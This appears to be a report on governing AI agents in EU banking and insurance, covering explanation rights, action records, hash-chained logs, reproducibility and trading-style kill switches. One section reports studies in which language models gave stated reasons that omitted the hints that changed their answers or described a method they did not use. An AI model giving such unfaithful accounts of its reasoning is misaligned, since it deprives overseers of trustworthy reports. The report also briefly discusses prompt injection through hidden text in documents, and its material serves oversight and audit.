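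Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions in which a human takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects on the affected person, and in her view harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In finance, it should therefore matter most when an employee uses a score to help decide on a consumer loan. A customer couldn't use Article 86 if a fraud model blocked her payment, because fraud detection isn't on the high-risk list.

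It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. A later amending law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept the August date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk systems before December 2027, and a borrower could reply that Annex III already lists them.

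The company that lost €60,000 has neither right, because it isn't a natural person. Any explanation it gets from the bank will depend on its contract and on payment law.

### What supervisors expect

Supervisors ask for explanations in more situations than these two rights cover. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) addresses insurance systems outside the high-risk category, such as an agent that settles motor claims. EIOPA bases its expectations on existing insurance law and DORA, and says the Opinion adds no new requirements. It expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to the recipient. Supervisors and auditors should get a comprehensive account of how the system works. Customers who ask should get a plain-language explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

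EIOPA accepts that a full explanation is sometimes impossible, especially for systems that process text, images or video. If there is no suitable alternative, an insurer may compensate with better data governance, stronger guardrails or more human oversight. An agent built on a language model would often qualify for this exception, but an insurer that could settle small claims with fixed rules has an alternative. More human oversight also looks like a weak substitute, because reviewers miss many errors when they approve long queues of proposals, and their job is harder without a reliable explanation.

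EIOPA's expectations rise with a system's possible impact, which it judges partly by how autonomously the system can act. An agent therefore has to meet a higher standard than an advisory tool, although its actions are harder to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues notice the same irony in banks' rules on model risk, where a model that nobody can explain tends to get a high risk rating, which leads to stricter demands for explanation.

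They propose a limited way out, speaking for themselves rather than for their institution. Supervisors could let a firm use a model that falls short of the explanation standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the shortfall is small and the use is not too risky. In return, the firm would accept safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, including tests by outsiders;
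- continuous monitoring of its output, with stricter data governance and human oversight;
- automatic circuit breakers for extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it proves flawed.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be more cautious about models that help calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could restrict these models to certain kinds of exposure or set a floor below which their results can't lower the requirement. These conditions would prevent a bank from justifying very low capital with a model it can't explain.

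The trade-off may be smaller than it looks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which found that complex models don't always predict better than simple ones. If a decision tree predicts as well as a neural network, the bank loses no accuracy by choosing the tree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers show how much a complex model improves on simpler ones under various conditions.

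Between May and August 2025, ECB and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most of the banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, especially the systems they had built themselves. Some could name the risk factors behind a result but not the detailed process. The banks did not share a definition of explainability, so some may have meant less than others when they called their models explainable.

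The supervisors recorded these answers without assessing them. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from such a small sample. They add that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reached results.

The banks' confidence also concerns older technology. They mainly used models based on decision trees, along with neural networks for fraud detection. None used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. SHAP works fairly well on the models they did use, so the workshops are poor evidence that the same banks could explain an agent's decisions. At some banks, "human in the loop" only meant that an employee would explain a credit decision if the customer asked. That employee didn't make the decision, so she can only repeat the software's explanation.

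### Whether a model's stated reasons are true

An agent built on a language model often writes out its reasoning as it works, and can be asked afterwards why it did something. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such text may read like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion, though a bank might be tempted to treat it as the explanation.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is true by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the addition. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They gave reasons for their wrong answers but almost never mentioned the pattern.

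In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that reason at length before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a detailed explanation is honest.

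Another Anthropic team traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation was false even though the answer was right, and testing only the model's answers would not have revealed this.

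In more encouraging work from 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing when a task is so hard that the model has to work it out in writing. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a long cash-flow forecast than to a quick choice, such as picking an account number from an invoice.

All these models are now out of date, and their percentages can't show how faithfully a current model reports its reasons, but a bank can apply the same method to the model it uses today. It could put 1,000 past invoices through a copy of its agent twice, once unchanged and once with an added line marking them "urgent". Suppose the line makes the agent pay early in 60 cases, and the agent mentions urgency in its stated reason in 15 of them. It disclosed the influence in 25% of those cases, give or take about 11 percentage points.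 The bank should also run some unchanged invoices twice to see how often the result varies by chance, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier updates the model.

Such a test can find only the influences that the testers thought to plant. Even so, a result like 25% would be a good reason not to include the agent's own explanations in letters to customers or show them to the reviewer.

People don't set an especially high standard for truthful explanations. The data analysts in the Anthropic experiment seldom mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated, and a loan officer may also give reasons that she put together after deciding. An agent's reasons may be no more truthful than hers, but they are much easier to check, because a bank can run the agent on the same case a thousand times with one detail changed.

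### Whether tests and limits can replace an explanation

Some supervisors come close to saying that nobody controls a model that nobody can explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, which has pointed out that people can't critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes further and forbids banks to consider a supplier's model fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. A bank that took this literally could hardly use a large language model, since even the suppliers can't fully explain how one works. American and Japanese guidance is more lenient and lets banks adapt their checks when a supplier withholds information.

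The best argument for the strict view is that tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. Suppose the cash-management agent recognises suppliers by name and ignores their account numbers. It could process 10,000 genuine invoices perfectly and then pay a fraudster who copied a supplier's name. A true explanation would have revealed the flaw before launch.

On the opposing view, the bank doesn't need to know how the agent recognises suppliers. If software holds every payment to a new account number, it will stop the fraudster's invoice anyway. The limit works even if the agent's explanation is false, whereas a false explanation may make an approver less careful. Test results can also be expressed as numbers. If an agent makes 3,000 independent test payments without an error, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%:

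3 / 3,000 = 0.001

At 400 payments a day, that still allows for two errors in a five-day week. The calculation assumes that real invoices resemble the test invoices, but fraudsters try to make theirs different.

Relying on tests and limits seems reasonable for payments between companies, because software can cap the loss. The case is weaker for the sole trader's credit limit. The bank could compare outcomes to find out whether its agent cuts women's limits more often than men's, but this wouldn't show why the agent cut this trader's. Where she has a right to an explanation, a high accuracy figure doesn't provide one. The strict view is therefore stronger for decisions that affect an individual, and a bank that can't truthfully explain such decisions should probably use a simpler model for them.

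An experiment could settle many of the remaining questions. Three teams of bank model reviewers would examine the same AI agents, some with planted flaws such as matching suppliers by name. All three teams would get test results and could run more tests. The second team would also get explanations the researchers knew to be true, and the third would get convincing but false ones. The researchers would count the flaws each team found and the sound agents it rejected. If the second team found many more flaws than the first, supervisors would have good reason to insist on explanations even where strict limits apply. If it found no more, they could accept tests and limits for payments. If the third team did worse than the first, a bank would be safer with no explanation than with an untested one.

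## Action records and audit

If the bank asks the agent why it misdirected the €60,000, the agent may invent a reason. Investigators therefore need an action record, which is stored evidence of the agent's instructions, what it read, which tools it used, what it did and under whose authority. Much of this evidence is short-lived. If the bank doesn't save what its supplier register returned at 10:02, it may be unable to recover that information in June, after someone has updated the register.

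### A record of the €60,000 payment

To reconstruct an action, an auditor needs the instruction, the authority behind it, the versions of the model and prompt, the data the agent read, each tool call and its result, any approval, and the final effect. A good record of the misdirected payment might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay supplier invoices when due and keep €5,000 in the main account," from the customer's finance director, 2 February |
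| Authority | The agent's own login, which allows payments to any account with no cap. An IT engineer set it up on 12 February. Compliance had approved recommendations only |
| Versions | The model's name and release date, version 14 of the bank's prompt, the list of tools |
| Data read | A full copy of invoice 0318, with an account number ending 7730. The supplier register's reply, with a number ending 2208 |
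| Tool calls and results | 10:02:07 moved €40,000, accepted. 10:02:11 drew €25,000, accepted. 10:02:15 looked up the supplier, reply received. 10:02:19 sent €60,000 to the account ending 7730, accepted |
| Approval | None, and the system asked for none |
| Final effect | €60,000 reached the account ending 7730 at 10:02:24. The supplier remains unpaid |

An investigator can see within minutes that the agent had the right account number from the register but used the one on the invoice, which a fraudster had probably altered. The authority row shows why nothing stopped the payment.

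If the bank had kept only the name of the invoice file and a note that the agent consulted the register, it would not know the cause, even with every other row intact. A fraudster may have altered the invoice, or someone may have changed the register and then restored it. The agent may have misread a digit or obeyed hidden text. The bank would have to repair a different system in each case, and a different party might bear the loss. Opening the invoice file now might not help, since the customer may have replaced it with a corrected copy.

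Without the authority row, investigators would know where the wrong number came from but not who had let the agent pay an unfamiliar account without approval. If the record ended with the "accepted" status from the payment interface, they would know that the bank had sent the money but not whether it had arrived.

Even the full record doesn't show why the model relied on the invoice over the register. The bank could investigate by rerunning the task with and without the invoice, but only if it had saved both documents. When several agents share a task, the record also needs the messages between them. If one agent reads the invoice and sends a two-line summary to the agent that pays, the paying agent never receives the invoice itself.

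### What EU law makes a firm record

| Rule | What it covers | What the firm must record | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Events that help to trace the system's operation and spot risks | Articles 19 and 26(6) set the period |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of those systems | The logs under the provider's control | At least six months |
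| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of those systems | The logs under the deployer's control | At least six months |
| DORA technical standard, Article 12 | A financial firm's technology | Access, changes, system activity, network traffic | The firm decides |
| Securities transaction reports | Trades in most listed instruments | The person or algorithm behind the decision and the execution | Five years for the order and trade data |

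The AI Act comes closest to requiring an action record, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include an agent that assesses a sole trader's credit, but not the cash-management agent. The Act lists minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match. A lender could therefore log the score, the new limit and the time, and argue that this makes the system traceable enough, although nobody could tell from these entries which invoices the agent had read.

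According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer only has to keep logs that are under its control, which may exclude whatever the model's supplier stores. Financial firms subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, and Article 19 applies the same rule to providers that are financial firms. The rule for financial firms sets no retention period of its own, so a cautious bank would keep logs for at least six months, or longer if financial law requires it.

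Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA found the Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complementary to existing requirements. One archive could therefore serve both sets of requirements. But a bank that deletes its logs after six months will no longer have them if the sole trader complains after a year.

DORA's logging rule also covers the cash-management agent. The technical standard (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) requires firms to log the events in the table, protect logs from tampering and deletion, detect logging failures, and synchronise their clocks. Without synchronised clocks, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent read the register before or after it paid.

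However, the standard presents logging as a safeguard "against intrusions and data misuse", and the agent in the example did not break into any system. A bank could probably comply by logging that an authorised system called the payment interface at 10:02:19, without recording the prompt or the invoice.

The German text of BaFin's guide on technology risk recommends complete logging of AI decisions, model versions and training data, depending on the risk and as far as data protection law allows. Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* (2026), a summary by an audit firm, presents this recommendation as a duty, stating that logging "must be detailed enough to allow every decision to be reconstructed".

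Since 2018, investment firms in securities markets have had to identify algorithms in their trade reports. A firm must report each trade to its national supervisor by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm made the investment decision or was responsible for the execution, the report must include a code for that algorithm, and the firm must use the code consistently. A supervisor could use the code to find every trade that a faulty agent made.

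The algorithm's identifier doesn't show the agent's instructions or what it had read. The rule also treats an algorithm as a set of code or a trading strategy. It is unclear whether a firm needs a new identifier when a supplier updates the language model inside its trading agent, because the agent's behaviour may change while the firm's own code stays the same. These reports don't cover payments.

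### How a hash chain reveals tampering

An engineer whose mistake caused the loss might be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and even a tiny change in the text gives a different number. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H( h(i − 1), entry i )

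A simplified version shows the effect. It starts from 0 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous result by 31, adds the amount in thousands of euros, and keeps the last three digits.

€40,000: 31 × 0 + 40 = 40, so 040

€25,000: 31 × 40 + 25 = 1,265, so 265

€60,000: 31 × 265 + 60 = 8,275, so 275

If someone later changes €25,000 to €20,000, the second result becomes 260 and the third becomes 120. An auditor who wrote down 275 at the time will notice the change. This toy function is easy to fool, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.

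Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The bank therefore has to deposit the latest hash regularly with somebody whom that person does not control, such as internal audit or a timestamping service. If it does so every hour, at most the last hour of entries can be rewritten without detection.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the agent makes a payment by a route that bypasses the log, the payment will be missing from the chain, but the chain will still look intact. The bank can reduce this risk by closing those routes and having its payment gateway save the entry before releasing any money.

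### Why running the model again may not help

An investigator can reproduce what most ordinary programs did by entering the same input again. A language model may respond differently because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Turning down a setting called temperature to zero should remove most of this randomness, but model suppliers don't always offer that setting, and they replace their models. The supplier register and the customer's inbox will also have changed since the original action.

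Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured some of these effects on 32 invented cases from credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management. Han ran them on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The first two releases gave the same verdicts, but the third changed 3 of the 32, always towards caution, for instance from "buy" to "hold". The fourth also differed from the first release, but on different cases, so a bank couldn't tell from the overall rate of changed verdicts which old decisions to re-examine. Anthropic had also removed the temperature setting from one of its newer models.

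With temperature at zero, a small model that Han ran locally repeated its usual verdict in all 320 runs. On a supplier's servers, one model deviated once in 320 runs and another once in 960. In the second deviation, the model referred a credit application to a person instead of approving it, with a defensible reason. Han treats these results only as evidence that a firm can't count on exact repetition, not as error rates.

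The same problem can arise without randomness. Han trained a simple credit model on 5,808 real applications, then retrained it on a larger set of 7,745. The two versions were almost equally accurate but produced different decisions for 23 of 1,937 other applicants. For one of them, the estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the 0.55 cutoff, which changed a refusal to a referral. A bank that had kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal or use that version to explain it truthfully.

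A model can also give repeatable answers that are useless. In another of Han's tests, a small language model with its temperature set to zero gave identical answers every time, but it approved all 32 real applicants, including 12 whom the earlier credit model had refused.

### Evidence as a condition of authority

Han concludes that a firm should give an agent only as much authority as its evidence can support. The "Verifiability Gap" is the difference between what an auditor would need to verify a decision and what the firm's stored evidence allows:

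gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

A firm can close the gap by saving fuller records, preserving the exact model and its settings, or giving the agent less authority. A supplier's update can also open a gap after launch, so Han wants firms to reauthorise an agent whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence changes materially.

The experiments support only part of Han's argument. Han acknowledges that they don't show how common such failures are in the industry. The multi-agent tests relied mostly on small models, and no study measured whether explanations were true. Han's propositions about how firms and networks of firms behave are largely untested. Exact replay also seems less important for payments than Han implies, because a bank that has saved the invoice and the register's reply can see where the wrong number came from without rerunning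 the model. A credit decision depends more on how the model weighs the facts, so there is a stronger case for keeping the old version of the model.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a live system whose agents check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The agents resolve about four in five cases the same day, while the previous process typically took two to three days. The logs recorded the agents' tool calls from the start, but the entries had no case number, so an auditor who began with a refused applicant couldn't reliably find the calls behind the refusal. To fix this, the team had to change the interface of every tool so that each call carried the case number.

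Internal auditors found another failure that monitoring had missed. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the new policy was still waiting for a person's sign-off, and the agents kept applying the old one. An action record therefore needs to include the version of each policy an agent applies, as well as the model version.

Guda and colleagues also match known threats to controls. Four of their six pairs bear on an agent that handles money.

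| Threat | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a document | The model sees only selected fields, and auditors compare the recorded reasons with the policy | A false value leads to a result that fits the policy |
| An agent with too many permissions | A list of permitted tools for each task | The agent misuses a permitted tool |
| Actions that nobody can trace | A case number on every tool call | The log format leaves out something important |
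| Agents acting with no checkpoint | All tool calls pass through one controlled gateway | A tool runs by another route |

Guda and colleagues prove that software can determine from a case number alone whether a record meets their conditions. The proof assumes that no tool runs outside the controlled path, that nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed, and that the permission settings are correct. They consider a bypassed gateway the main practical danger, and concede that a complete record may document a wrong decision. Their account of the deployment is hard to check because its audit records are confidential.

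### What internal auditors would test

Internal audit, the third line of defence, shouldn't help design the agent it will later examine. DORA requires regular audits of a firm's technology risk management by auditors with enough technical knowledge and independence. When auditing an agent, they have to test whether the records are complete, whether the limits worked and whether someone approved each change.

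Auditors should sample payments from the bank's payment ledger and ask for the record behind each one, because a sample from the agent's own log would miss any payment that bypassed it. They should also pick entries from the agent's log and look for the matching payments in the ledger, which would expose entries for payments that never happened. If they draw 60 payments at random from the ledger and can reconstruct all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of payments lack a usable record.

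The auditors can check changes by comparing the versions in the action records with the approved versions. The DORA standard requires firms to document each change and to keep those who approve it independent of those who request or make it. In the example, version 14 of the prompt and the payment tool would appear in the records from February without a matching approval from compliance. The auditors could have found the missing approval before the agent paid the wrong account.

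This check misses a supplier's unannounced changes, which BaFin lists among the difficulties of testing purchased models. A bank could run the same 200 old invoices through a copy of its agent every night and investigate if the results change more than usual.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

Most banks will rent the language model inside an agent. If the model supports a critical or important function, as it probably does when the agent sends customers' payments, DORA requires the contract to let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients. BaFin wants these rights to extend to subcontractors, so that an auditor can see AI logs, training environments and security measures. According to Jones Day, BaFin's guide also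 expects contracts to cover incident reporting and the portability of models and data.

In its July 2025 guide on outsourcing cloud services, the ECB asks banks to use their own expertise to monitor cloud suppliers, rather than rely entirely on the suppliers' reports and certificates. It also considers joint audits by several banks good practice, which would help smaller banks because a large technology company has little reason to negotiate with each of them. But the guide covers cloud services in general, including continuity, data security and exit plans, so a bank could follow it and still be unable to reconstruct a payment made by an AI agent.

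The bank can save everything its systems exchange with the model, including prompts, documents, replies and tool requests. It usually can't inspect the model's parameters or training data, and some suppliers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Seeing the parameters wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers why the model chose one account over another. Visiting the supplier's data centre can establish whether the servers are secure, but not why the payment was made.

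Other contract terms would be more useful to an investigator. The supplier could promise to give notice before changing a model, keep a version fixed for a stated period, provide access to retired versions, and keep its logs for as long as the bank keeps its own. Baker Tilly warns that banks generally can't export proprietary models and need a fallback, such as an open-source model. A bank that runs a model on its own servers can keep the exact version, but must also maintain and secure it.

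Dependence on a few suppliers could also make many firms lose evidence at once. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit assessments each year. A change by one supplier could therefore affect many lenders, although the data don't show that any lender lost the ability to reconstruct a decision.

### The case against recording everything

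A full action record contains invoices, emails and bank details, often about people who don't know the agent exists. The GDPR requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act doesn't override this, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows. DORA's technical standard also lets firms keep evidence about technology incidents only as long as its purpose requires, according to a passage that the Council of the EU reproduced in a correction. A large archive of customers' documents would also attract thieves.

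A bank can meet much of this objection by separating the log from the documents. The hash chain holds only a hash of each invoice, and the bank keeps the invoice itself in a restricted store with its own deletion date. When the bank deletes the invoice, the chain stays intact. Guda and colleagues replace names and other identifying details with codes before the model sees them, and keep the key in a controlled environment. The bank still loses some ability to investigate when it deletes documents, so it needs to set the deletion date with complaints and legal claims in mind.

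Storing action records is cheap. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and each record takes half a megabyte, a year of records comes to about 1.8 terabytes. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing them costs roughly €440 a year. Rebuilding old tools to pass on a case number, as the US team had to do, will usually cost far more, and so will keeping old models working.

Most of these records never need to be read, so they are useful even if, as critics also point out, nobody will read so many. If every entry has a case number, an investigator can retrieve the few dozen that belong to one payment, and the search doesn't become much slower as the archive grows. Software can check every record for missing fields. But an archive that people open only after a loss won't prevent that loss, so a bank shouldn't present it as a substitute for limits.

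The bank also doesn't have to record every action in the same detail. An agent that reads an account balance can leave a one-line entry, while one that pays a new supplier should leave the full record. Han's argument that a firm needs more evidence as it delegates more authority supports this approach.

### A blind reconstruction test

A bank can test whether its action records are good enough before it has to rely on them. One team runs the agent in a copy of the bank's systems and plants 100 errors with known causes, such as altered invoices, outdated registers, hidden instructions and permissions that are too broad. Another team, which doesn't know the causes, gets only the action records. For each error, it names the cause, the person who authorised the action and the control that should have stopped it, and says how sure it is. If it names the right cause in 90 cases, the estimated success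 rate is 90%, give or take about six percentage points. The bank should count confident wrong answers separately, because they could lead it to repair the wrong system or blame the wrong person.

The bank can then remove one field at a time and give the records to new teams. If removing the copies of documents lowers the success rate to 50%, the bank has a good reason to keep them despite the loss of privacy. If removing the model's written reasoning doesn't change the rate, the bank could delete that text sooner. It should repeat the test a year later, after the supplier has replaced the model and the registers have changed, because real complaints often arrive that late. If the teams still found the right causes, supervisors could accept the records as sufficient even where nobody can run the old model again. If they failed mainly on credit decisions, that would support Han's demand that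 firms preserve the model itself or let the agent decide less.

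## Stopping a system: what algorithmic trading rules show

Records of an agent's actions help investigators after a loss, but someone has to stop the agent first. European firms have the most practice at this in securities markets, where MiFID II, the EU directive on investment firms and trading venues, governs trading algorithms. Its rules are the most detailed in European financial law on machines that act without approval for each action. They list the controls a firm must have and the staff who must operate them, and they set a deadline in seconds for alerts.

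### Which programs the rules cover

Article 17 of MiFID II applies to algorithmic trading by investment firms, in which a program automatically determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. In a supervisory briefing of 26 February, ESMA (2026) defined an algorithm as "a computerised set of instructions or rules" that determines such features autonomously.

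According to ESMA, a firm can't avoid the algorithmic trading rules by having a trader approve each order, because the program has still determined part of the order. The firm still needs software limits and a way to stop the program. The rules don't cover a program that only points out an investment opportunity, provided that no algorithm executes the order.

An AI agent that chose shares and sent orders to an exchange would fall under these rules. The cash-management agent doesn't, because it makes payments. If the bank also let it invest customers' spare cash in listed bonds, these rules would require all the controls below for a €10,000 bond order but none of them for a €60,000 payment.

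Firms must also notify their national supervisor that they trade by algorithm. The supervisor can then ask at any time for details of their strategies, systems, limits, controls and tests. Nobody has to send a similar notice about an agent that makes payments, so a bank's supervisor may not know the agent exists.

### From the first test to the yearly review

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard, requires a firm to test a program in an environment separate from live trading before launching or substantially updating it. The tests must show that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary. A person designated by senior management then authorises the launch. The firm must record who made each later change, who approved it, and when.

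Before launch, the firm must also set limits on the number of securities and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions the program may build up. The standard's introduction calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at first, even if the program has already worked well on another venue. A bank could launch a payments agent in the same way, starting with twenty customers and a cap of €1,000 per payment.

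Once the program is live, software must check every order before it leaves the firm. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits block orders of unusual value or size. A message limit stops the program from sending an exchange too many messages. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and disables the system after a set number of runs, until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

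Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The standard requires a response as soon as possible but sets no fixed time limit for it.

The standard requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm therefore has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Compliance staff must have direct access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The law requires the function only to cancel orders, so a faulty program could send new ones a moment later. A separate article requires arrangements for shutting down the program without disrupting the market, and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind.

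Every year, the risk function reviews the algorithms, their governance, the continuity plans and the firm's compliance with Article 17. Internal audit checks the resulting report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades recorded in the previous six months.

The amended text in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading* now refers to DORA for system capacity, continuity plans and testing. Trading firms are therefore subject to both general technology rules and specific controls on one kind of action. Supporters of specific limits want something similar for agents that make payments.

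### How much money moves before a stop

The money at risk before a halt depends on how fast the system acts, how much each action is worth and how long people or software take to stop it:

exposure = actions per minute × value per action × minutes to detect and halt

If a faulty agent makes 30 payments a minute of €500 each, and the bank needs 12 minutes to notice and stop it, the exposure is

30 × €500 × 12 = €180,000

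Each trading control reduces a particular term, and most have an equivalent for payments.

| Term | Control in trading | Equivalent for a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Message limits | A cap on payments per minute |
| Value per action | Maximum order value and volume | A cap on each payment |
| Minutes to detect | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds | Alerts for an unusual pace or payee |
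| Minutes to halt | Kill function and shutdown arrangements | A payment gateway that stops accepting the agent's login |
| Actions per minute × minutes | A throttle that disables the system after a set number of runs | A maximum number of payments before a person must restart the agent |

The throttle is especially useful because it works even if nobody is watching. If it disables the agent after 60 payments, the exposure can't exceed €30,000, however long the staff take to respond. An automatic halt can reduce the exposure further, to about €1,250 if software stops the agent five seconds after the fault begins. Testing before launch doesn't appear in the formula because it makes a fault less likely without limiting what the fault costs.

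The formula assumes that every payment is wrong. A quieter fault can cost more. Suppose only one payment in a hundred goes to the wrong account, and nobody notices until suppliers complain after ten working days of eight hours, or 4,800 minutes:

30 × €500 × 4,800 × 0.01 = €720,000

That is four times the cost of the complete failure, and neither a speed limit nor a daily cap would help, because both have to allow the 99 correct payments. A kill function's effectiveness is limited by the detection that triggers it.

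### Knight Capital, 2012

The American broker Knight Capital had hardly any of these controls on the system that failed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a new type of order triggered that function. It no longer kept count of the shares already bought or sold, so the server kept sending orders.

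Within 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell, and lost over $460 million on these positions. On average, the system made almost 89,000 trades and built up roughly $148 million of unwanted positions each minute.

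Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected. At the average pace, the trades would have reached it in about a second, but no software enforced the limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

An internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the faulty function before the market opened, starting at about 8:01, but it wasn't designed to send alerts and staff generally didn't read these messages. Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned. While looking for the fault, its technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. Bank staff should therefore be able to stop a system before they understand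 what is wrong with it.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) also criticised how Knight reviewed its controls. Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A European firm could make the same mistake in its annual self-assessment.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup had many more controls, and they prevented most of the damage. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

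At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The others were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block should have shown the value of the whole basket, but without the data feed it showed only a message that the figure couldn't be found. A final window showed the basket's remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

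| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm's system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade over the day | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order. But the system had no hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved beyond a threshold. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

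The halt was also slow. The algorithm began at 08:56:40, and the trader didn't notice an unexpected position until 09:07, more than ten minutes later. The trader then found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. At its average rate of about $100 million a minute, the algorithm sold roughly $350 million in those last three and a half minutes. The people responsible for monitoring did worse. The desk covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts the team should have seen, didn't send an email until 09:31, after the order had been cancelled.

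Citigroup lost $48 million, and its error coincided with a brief fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares outside Britain. The FCA fined its London firm £27,766,200, and the PRA fined it another £33,880,000. In *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), BaFin announced a fine of €12,975,000 for the group's German firm, which had lacked effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders. The PRA and BaFin applied British and German versions of Article 17(1).

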